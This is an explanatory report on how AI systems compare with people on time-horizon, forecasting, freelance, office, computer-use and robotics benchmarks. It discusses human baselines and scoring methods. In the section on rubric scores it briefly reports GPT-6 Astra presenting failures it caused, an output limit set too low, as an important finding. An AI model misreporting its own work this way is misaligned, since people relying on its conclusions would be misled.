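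The agent from the earlier example has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. If people had a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.3, their success rate would fall more slowly as tasks got longer, and both would succeed 77% of the time on 30-minute tasks. The agent would be more reliable than people only on shorter tasks, so its horizon relative to people would be 30 minutes.

If the agent's 50% horizon rises to eight hours with the same slope, the two curves cross at eight hours. The relative horizon has then grown sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for the usual one. In general, each doubling of the usual horizon produces s / (s − r) doublings of the relative horizon, where s is the agent's slope and r is the human slope. Here that ratio is 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. It grows as the two slopes get closer.

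This helps explain why progress appears much faster under the proposal. By its calculation, the relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Extending the trend suggested that AI would match human reliability on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

The main objection is that the human data may understate how reliably people can finish long tasks. METR has played down its figures for human reliability because participants had little incentive to finish these tasks. Someone who gives up after two hours counts as a failure even if they could have finished in six. The original study also limited people to eight hours, so their success rate was bound to fall on tasks near that length. The limit would have affected agents much less, because they usually work faster.

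The relative horizon is also very sensitive to such problems. A discussion of the proposal, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, takes its title from a result equal to about 840,000 years. The two curves are nearly parallel, so they can cross almost anywhere, and a crossing so far beyond the data has no practical meaning. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's relative horizon would be only 35.9 minutes.

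The proposal accepts that METR needs better human baselines, but argues that the forecast is less sensitive to them than the current estimate is. With the stronger human baseline, the forecast date for AI matching people moves only from early to late 2026. The shift is small because the forecast assumes that the relative horizon doubles every 1.9 months, which would quickly erase even a large human lead. This small shift is weak support for the forecast itself, because the growth rate comes from the same doubtful human data.

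The 50% horizon avoids this problem by leaving out human reliability, but that means it can't show whether people or models are ahead. A model with a one-work-week horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people a work week, and we don't know how often people would fail on the same tasks.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on tasks its employees had delegated to its models. The 46% rate for tasks of two to four hours is much lower than METR's results would suggest, since a model with a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier example would complete about 91% of METR's tasks of that length.

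In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The 80% horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google's, as Faisal reports. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam attributes the gap to selection, saying that tests a program can mark as a success or failure leave out the messier parts of real work.

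METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks, which supports Naam's explanation. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

One objection to the comparison is that Naam uses benchmark horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than horizons measured directly. For the best models on September 1, 2026, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would be about 132 hours, more than three work weeks, whereas METR's own update put recent models at about one work week. Some of the 133-fold gap may therefore come from converting index scores into horizons.

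Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, but an employee can ask a model to fix a bug that doesn't exist or use data it can't open. Impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the agent's 80% horizon would drop from 24 minutes to 11, because it would have to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Its 50% horizon would drop from 120 minutes to 93. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

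The two measures may also be based on different people's speeds. METR bases task lengths on people who are new to a project, while an employee who delegates a task usually knows the project well. Suppose a job would take that employee three hours and a newcomer 15. METR would treat it as a 15-hour task, on which a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed about 70% of the time. If OpenAI's lengths reflect employees' own speed, this difference could explain much, but probably not all, of the gap between 91% and 46%.

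Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But employees choose what to delegate, and as models improve, they may hand over harder or vaguer tasks of the same length. That would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting much better at any given task. Giving old and new models the same sample of delegated tasks would separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks.

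The same sample could provide a human baseline, which the internal data lack. A colleague given only the written request and unable to ask questions would also fail at some of these tasks. The 46% therefore shows that models often need help with real work, but not whether humans would do better, or by how much.

Some of Naam's critics suggest that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's at real work. Anthropic has not published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check this. Even if true, it would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse on the companies' own employees' tasks than their benchmark scores would predict.

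## Judgment with slow or unclear feedback: research design and forecasting

No program can check whether a new line of research is worth pursuing, and people may need years to find out. METR's November 2026 update included a few tasks that require this kind of judgment, and AI models fell short on them even though their time horizons kept growing. Forecasting world events also takes judgment, but forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. By July 2026, the best AI forecasting systems had roughly caught up with leading human forecasters.

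### Designing tests that METR would use

In one of the new tasks from Kinniment and colleagues, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. A good design has to measure something that matters, leave no easy way to cheat and be affordable to run. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the models' designs useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use.

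However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, because METR would have little reason to use a competent design that repeated an existing test or cost too much.

Neither account reports the number of designs or raters, or whether the raters knew that a model had written the designs. The number of designs matters a lot. If METR's staff would find one in ten of their own first drafts useful, an equally good model would have a 35% chance of producing nothing useful in ten tries, but only a 4% chance in 30.

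The accounts also don't include scores for designs by people. Even in a blind comparison, METR's staff would have an advantage over a model, because they know which evaluations METR needs and which it has already tried.

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), shows how much a verdict can depend on whether automated tests or people do the scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when reviewers examined 15 of its submissions by hand, they found none ready to merge. Even the four that had passed every test needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, mostly on things the tests didn't cover, such as documentation.

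A strict human standard can also hide progress. If a design must meet five separate requirements and a model has an independent 80% chance of meeting each, only about a third of its designs will meet all five. The model could improve a lot on every requirement before its designs started to pass regularly.

Early results from InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, point the same way as METR's. Based on these results, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no. But automating research is a higher standard than outperforming one researcher at one part of the job.

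### Rating philosophical arguments

In METR's other judgment task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task was probably based on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. Cooper, one of the dataset's creators, explains that AI systems could help people understand and manage the risks of AI, but that much of this work offers no practical way to test an answer against reality and depends instead on the kind of argument that philosophers use.

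*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that LMCA contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. In a made-up example, the position is that we owe nothing to people who don't exist yet. The critique is that it would then be fine to bury poison that will leak out in 200 years. A human rater scores each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including how central it is to the position, how strong and correct it is, and how clearly it is written. The model reads the same material and gives its own scores.

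Researchers have compared the two sets of scores in different ways. Epoch AI reports the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the human experts' average, multiplied by 100. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* adds up the differences between the model's scores and the rater's, with half the weight on the overall rating. A model that gave every critique an overall rating 0.2 too high could have a perfect correlation but would lose at least 0.1 points under the second method.

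People don't agree perfectly with one another either. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the creators estimate from their agreement that the highest achievable score is about 85. A model that scored 80 would therefore be close to the maximum, though it might appear to be 20 points short. The press accounts of METR's update omit the size of the human lead.

### People as both the standard and the competitor

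A model can score well on LMCA only if its judgments match those of the human raters, so correctly identifying a flaw that all the raters had missed would lower its score. How much this favors people depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes.

Suppose the standard is the average rating of five people. Each rating is the argument's true quality plus an individual error, and the variance of these errors is half that of true quality. A perfect judge, who always gives the true quality, matches this standard much more closely than a sixth person who makes errors like those of the other five. But suppose all six people also share a taste, perhaps for the style of argument common in their field, and this adds a shared error with the same variance as the individual ones.

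| Errors in people's ratings | Perfect judge's score | Sixth person's score | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 95 | 78 | −17 |
| Individual and shared | 79 | 84 | +5 |

In the second case, an ordinary rater beats a judge who is never wrong. Checking agreement among the raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because their shared taste raises the correlation between any two of them from 0.67 to 0.75.

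LMCA's raters discuss large disagreements and revise their scores, which could add to this effect. The discussions remove careless errors but also bring the raters' opinions closer together, and a model takes no part in them. Researchers also have to leave a person's own ratings out of the average when they score that person. In the first row of the table, including them would raise a person's score from 78 to 86.

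*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* asks whether the experts' ratings can also be used to improve models' reasoning. A model trained on them would probably agree with the experts more often, but it might have learned only their tastes. Ratings from experts with a different background would help to show whether its reasoning had improved.

### How events score a forecast

Forecasting avoids this circularity because forecasts are judged against what happens. Each forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the two, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 and one of 0.7 scores 0.09. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.49. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

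Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Its professional forecasters put the chance at 78% and AI systems put it at 20%. He didn't attend, so the professionals scored 0.61 and the AI systems 0.04, where lower is better. The professionals had given too much weight to his attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump.

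One question says little about skill, however. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. Yet the exaggerated forecast gets the better score 70% of the time, so it takes a long series of questions to show that exaggerating is worse.

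Epoch AI notes that the answers to forecasting questions can't be in a model's training data, because they don't exist when forecasters submit their predictions. Tests on past events lack this protection, since a web search may turn up pages written afterward. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier studies by Metaculus, describes a test of the AIA Forecaster system on past events. The system scored 0.108, slightly better than top human forecasters' 0.111 (lower is better), and about 1.65% of its search results leaked information. A live test against prediction markets had only 64 questions, too few to show whether the system or the markets forecast better.

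### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually adds questions about future events. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet or vote on events such as elections. A program generates the others from databases, such as those of stock prices or armed conflicts. The institute compares AI systems with the general public and with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

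When the Forecasting Research Institute first compared human and AI forecasters in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and the public's median forecast ranked ahead of every model. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd place, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster could get these scores by giving every event that happened a probability of about 72% or 68%, respectively.

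Models had been improving by about 0.016 points a year, a rate that would close the 0.020 gap in 15 months. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, a few months before that central date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that they could shift as more events were decided.

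A small test can miss a real difference between two forecasters, so a p-value of 0.41 doesn't prove that they are equally good. If the gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average gap of 0.02 with reasonable confidence takes at least 200 questions, and detecting an average gap of 0.005 takes about 3,600.

### Disputes over the human baseline

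The strongest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The institute therefore has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions, and those estimates become less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would remove most of this problem.

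The gap between humans and AI also depends on the type of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that an early claim of parity relied on a ranking that included only questions generated from databases. These suit AI well because they come with a long series of past values and the results arrive quickly. On market questions, superforecasters were still ahead in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better.

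But market questions have their own weakness, because forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster improved on it. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and 442 had scored worse on these questions than the price they were shown. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the usual 5% level.

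The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating the price. Their scores may therefore be similar only because both stayed close to the price, which was someone else's forecast. The institute could test this by hiding the price from both the superforecasters and the system.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post raised another objection, that the comparison sets a single model's forecast against the median of a crowd, where individual errors partly cancel out. If each superforecaster's predictions were typically off by 15 percentage points, and their errors were independent, averaging the predictions of nine superforecasters would improve the Brier score by 0.02, which was the whole human lead in October 2025. The true benefit would be smaller, because forecasters read the same news and share some of their errors. Still, the best models may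 have matched a typical superforecaster well before they matched the group.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares similar-sized groups of human and automated forecasters. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots and a team of hand-picked professionals answers some of the same questions. Both sides forecast during the same season, so the human baseline doesn't go out of date. In the January to May 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. According to Metaculus, ten professionals answered 99 of these questions as a baseline for the ten highest-ranked bots.

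In the second quarter of 2025, ten professionals answered 96 of the tournament's 348 questions and easily beat a team of the top ten bots. Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. Its later review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, noted that previous claims that AI had matched superforecasters contradicted the standings in Metaculus's own tests and on ForecastBench.

| Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
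| April–June 2025 | Metaculus, ten professionals and top ten bots | People far ahead |
| October 2025 | ForecastBench, Brier score | People ahead, 0.081 to 0.101 |

| April 2026 | ForecastBench, market questions only | People ahead, 80.3 to 75.8 |
| July 2026 | ForecastBench | No clear difference |

Also in July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would score around 31 on a scale where top professionals score 36, and would match them in about six months. This assumed that forecasting software built around a model gives it a nine-month lead over the model alone. The estimate of that lead was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too low. A few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident they could beat the AI systems.

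### Is the lead in judgment or in how people measure it?

People had a clear lead over AI in forecasting in 2025, but on ForecastBench it had almost disappeared by mid-2026. If people were better than AI at judgment in general, they should still have a clear lead there. Their lead on METR's tasks therefore probably has a narrower cause.

Biased measurement could be part of the explanation, particularly for the philosophy task, where a model loses points whenever it disagrees with people, even if it is right. It is less convincing for the evaluation designs, because METR's staff had a practical reason to want useful designs and rated the newer models higher than the older ones.

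A lack of feedback is another likely cause. Developers can improve a forecasting system with thousands of questions whose answers are now known, but there is no comparable collection of evaluation designs with reliable scores. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. The ForecastBench results of April 2026 fit this explanation, since AI did best where past data were plentiful and results came quickly. Every question was scored against actual events, so no human judge could have favored people.

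If humans lead here because feedback is slow or unclear, better automatic judges could reduce that lead. METR suggested in 2025 that language models might judge work well enough to provide a training signal for tasks that tests can't score. But those judges could also pass on human tastes or reward research designs that only look good.

Besides being scored differently, forecasting and research design require different judgments. A forecaster is given a question and answers with a number, while someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth asking. An AI system could match people at forecasting and still be worse at research design.

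To separate these explanations, METR could run a mix of evaluations designed by its staff and by models, then check a year later which ones had best predicted how well AI systems did at real work. If the staff's designs predicted better, people would have a real lead in judgment. If both groups predicted equally well but raters had preferred the staff's designs, the apparent lead would have come from how the designs were rated. The test would be slow and expensive, and a handful of designs wouldn't be enough to settle the question. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are much harder to study than others, and especially hard to quantify.

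## Paid and everyday work

Clients and employers judge most paid work by whether they can use it. Several benchmarks now apply a similar standard to AI agents, with tasks from freelance jobs, offices and professional projects. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance jobs, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Most of these benchmarks don't measure how often people would fail at the same tasks.

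Earlier benchmarks covered little of this work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks leaned heavily toward programming, while most jobs and pay are in other kinds of work.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, a job that took a freelancer 60 hours. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

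An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work without asking questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the benchmark score is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

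In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) put the top score at 4% in February 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, equivalent to almost 100 projects. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both only a few months old, each scored about 21%.

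Better test conditions may explain a little of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Later agents had more time and more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% under the new conditions. So most of the later increase probably came from better models and better software around them.

The share of projects an agent passes can also differ from the share of the total pay it would earn. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half the share of projects it passed. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% score doesn't show whether it also did better on the cheaper projects.

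Judging has become harder as well. Judges in the original study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is likely when nearly all the work fails. Two judges who each approved a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. If they each approved a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement on the newest results would be much stronger evidence that the judges are reliable. In 2025, judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, which is long enough to notice a missing video but perhaps not a subtle mistake in an architectural plan.

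### Which projects still fail

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that judges found in 2025 into four overlapping groups.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, and a floor plan did not match the client's sketch. Agents did best at sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts. They struggled with architecture, games and websites, where finding a mistake often means looking at the result from several angles or trying it out.

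No similar breakdown appears to be public for the projects that Claude Fable 5.2 failed. Missing and corrupted files are probably less common now, because an agent can learn to open and check its own work. Problems with visual quality and consistency are likely to last longer, because fixing them requires the agent to see what is wrong and know how to improve it.

Some failures may also come from the tools. Brand and Burnham point out that some agents used a Linux desktop that did not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. Those agents had to use less capable substitutes, a restriction the freelancers did not have.

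### Office tasks in a blind comparison

In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, but GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and research.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and supplied finished examples. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other members of the same occupation compare the professional's work with a model's, with neither labelled.

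The comparison is not perfectly blind, because models have recognizable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Judges agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. Two equally good workers who tied in 14% of comparisons and split the rest evenly would each win or tie 57% of the time (43% + 14%). GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that level, so the human lead on these tasks was gone. Mercor, the company behind a similar benchmark, lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks in its *GDPval* ranking.

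However, each GDPval task comes with all the necessary context, whereas workers often have to find out what a client wants, which files matter and what a colleague has already tried. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, their performance fell. Web search also gives models an advantage on a few tasks, according to Brand and Burnham. About 5% ask for work as of a date that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, so a model can look up what happened.

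### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its employees do regularly, with more of the context that GDPval leaves out. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher had agents try his own tasks and the agents failed all of them.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the larger test from October 2026 in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee would get. The models worked without human help and attempted each task only once, so the test does not measure reliability across repeats.

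In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI scored the models' results against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Epoch AI's staff would have rejected every result or asked for changes.

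Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

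The 65% average excludes making basic charts, a task Epoch AI dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it also lowers the models' average scores, much as adversarial filtering does. If Epoch AI keeps removing them, the average could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the staff's work.

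### How work can score 65% and be unusable

A rubric score adds up the requirements that a piece of work meets, but one missed requirement can make the rest worthless. In a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. On a hypothetical ten-item rubric, the experiment might score 80% for a good question, working code, a clear chart and five other items. It would lose points only for the limit and the conclusion, even though the conclusion would mislead anyone who relied on it.

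Rubrics can also give easy and hard requirements the same weight, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. The remaining items may take most of the time. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much an agent's partial-credit score can differ from the share of work it finishes. More than 250 experts in fields from law to manufacturing contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Programs do most of the scoring by comparing an agent's files with the expert's. The table gives the results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5.

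| Group of tasks | Average score with partial credit | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest (67 tasks) | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Broad sample of fields (55 tasks) | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Hardest (38 tasks) | 11.2% | 0% |

The average score was about 65% both here and at Epoch AI. More than a third of the easiest tasks here received full marks, but none of the results at Epoch AI were acceptable. The average alone therefore doesn't measure how much of the work is ready to use.

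Many of the Berkeley tasks deal with this problem by requiring the work to pass an essential check before it can earn any points. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

Codex earned full marks on 24.0% of the tasks overall, the highest result in the paper. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported 26.2% in July and described it as a share of all 1,490 assignments. The paper's results cover only the public tasks, about a tenth of the total. With roughly 150 tasks, a score of 24% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between the two figures is small. Both are probably out of date, since the tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

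Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in one setup to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents without specialist knowledge often wrote a quick script instead of using the software an expert would have chosen.

A model that often fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person seven hours, and checking a model's attempt takes one hour. If the model succeeds 40% of the time and the person does the whole task after each failure, the average time per task falls to 5.2 hours (1 + 0.6 × 7). The model is worth trying if it succeeds more than one time in seven. When it fails, the person loses the hour spent checking, unless the attempt is worth repairing. This may be why people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, a pattern that Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports from its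 polling. The calculation assumes that the person notices every mistake, which could be hard with a convincing report like GPT-6 Astra's.

### Everyday computer use

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. After each task, a program checks whether the computer is in the right state, for example whether a file has the correct contents. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best AI score in Stanford HAI's 2026 report was 66%, about six points lower.

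People have probably lost that lead, though the newest score doesn't prove it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, slightly above the human baseline, but that baseline comes from the original version, which has different tasks. The model took roughly 40 minutes per task in the new version, while Sun and colleagues list the original tasks as taking minutes. This suggests the new tasks are harder, in which case the model would probably score above 72% on the original ones.

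Top human players still have a large lead over AI in one long test of computer use, the strategy game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty in October 2026. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top players won an estimated 85%. On a sequel released in 2026, which models know less about, GPT-6 Astra won 35% at the highest difficulty and top players won about 95%. The results don't show whether a typical person would beat the model.

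### Whether people attempted the same tasks

The best agent on ShellBench, another test of AI agents, scores 62.5%. That score doesn't show that people do better unless people attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. On the original OSWorld, people completed 72% of the tasks, so an agent that scored 75% would be ahead of them despite failing a quarter of the tasks.

| Test | Source of tasks | Judge | Human baseline | Latest score |
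|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | Three people, by majority | One professional's finished work, which counts as 100% | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks based on professionals' own work | Professionals in the same occupation, without labels | One professional's work on each task | 74% wins or ties (February 2026); 79.9% on Mercor's undated ranking |
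| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Epoch AI's regular work | Rubric for employees' work | A required standard, not a measured score | 65% (October 2026); no model met the standard in November |
| OSWorld, original | Tasks written for the test | Program | 72% | 66% (2026 AI Index) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | New set of computer tasks | – | – | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' completed projects | Mostly programs | None | 24.0% (mid-2026) |

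The original OSWorld comes closest to meeting the condition, because it has a measured human score on the same tasks. GDPval also meets much of it, since people and models worked from the same requests and the same judges compared the results. But the professionals had written the requests themselves, so they knew exactly what the requests meant, and they did not have to work at a model's speed.

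The Remote Labor Index only partly meets the condition. Professionals completed the same projects, but for real clients, with their own software and often over many days. The benchmark also includes only finished work that passed the researchers' review. It leaves out jobs where freelancers missed deadlines or disappointed clients, so the human score is 100% by design.

A second freelancer working from the same brief would not always match the first. If judges accepted the second freelancer's work 60% of the time, the human lead over Claude Fable 5.2 would be about 19 points instead of 59, and at 35% the model would be ahead.

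Epoch AI's test and the Berkeley benchmark do not meet the condition. Epoch AI's test has a clear standard and is good evidence that the models can't yet replace the organization's staff on these tasks. But employees' first drafts often need changes too, and the published results include no average rubric score for those drafts. In the Berkeley benchmark, each expert had days or weeks for the original project, while agents had at most five hours, and no second expert tried the same task. OpenAI's data on delegated work also lack a human baseline.

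Researchers could measure the missing human baseline for the Remote Labor Index by hiring new freelancers for a random sample of its projects. At the average price of $633, 60 projects would cost about $38,000. The freelancers would get the same briefs and files as the agents and could not question the client. Judges would not know whose work they were seeing. The human score would have a standard error of about six points, small enough to distinguish a 60-point lead from a 20-point one.

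## Household and other physical tasks

People are still much better than robots at many physical tasks, including simple chores. In simulated contests, the best robot software completed 12.4% of household tasks in 2025 and 48.2% in 2026. On real robot arms, the best of ten programs succeeded in 12.8% of trials in July 2026, while people operating the same arms remotely always succeeded. Driving is an exception, since Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers average over the same distance in the same areas.

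### Where the 12% figure comes from

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a summary of one chapter of the AI Index, states that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks." According to the full chapter, this figure comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which simulated robots worked in simulated homes. The tasks were real only in that they came from surveys about which chores people wanted robots to do.

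The summary contrasts this result with a score of 89.4% on RLBench. RLBench's tasks are much shorter, such as picking up or stacking objects, which probably explains much of the gap. The summary attributes the gap to the difference between predictable labs and unpredictable homes, but both scores come from simulations.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 household tasks, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). A task counts as a full success only if the robot meets every goal condition, so a robot that puts away five of six plates fails. The contest's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit for the goals a robot achieves. The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 26%.

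The robots had twice the average time people took to do the same task by operating the simulated robot remotely. Developers could also train their software on 200 of these human demonstrations per task. The test changed the positions of the objects and the robot but included no new tasks or kinds of objects, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's report. The 12.4% therefore measures how well robots did chores they had trained on, which is easier than helping in an unfamiliar home.

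### The 2026 contest

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled the number of tasks to 100, added four simulated homes to the original three, and cut the time limit to 1.5 times the human average. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the official results and tests of their own system, which came second.

| System | Tasks | Test layouts | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
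| 2025 winner | Original 50 | Private | 12.4% |
| 2025 winner | Original 50 | Public | 11.2% |
| 2026 runner-up | Original 50 | Public | 38.1% |
| 2026 runner-up | All 100 | Private | 41.2% |
| 2026 winner, The North Star | All 100 | Private | 48.2% |

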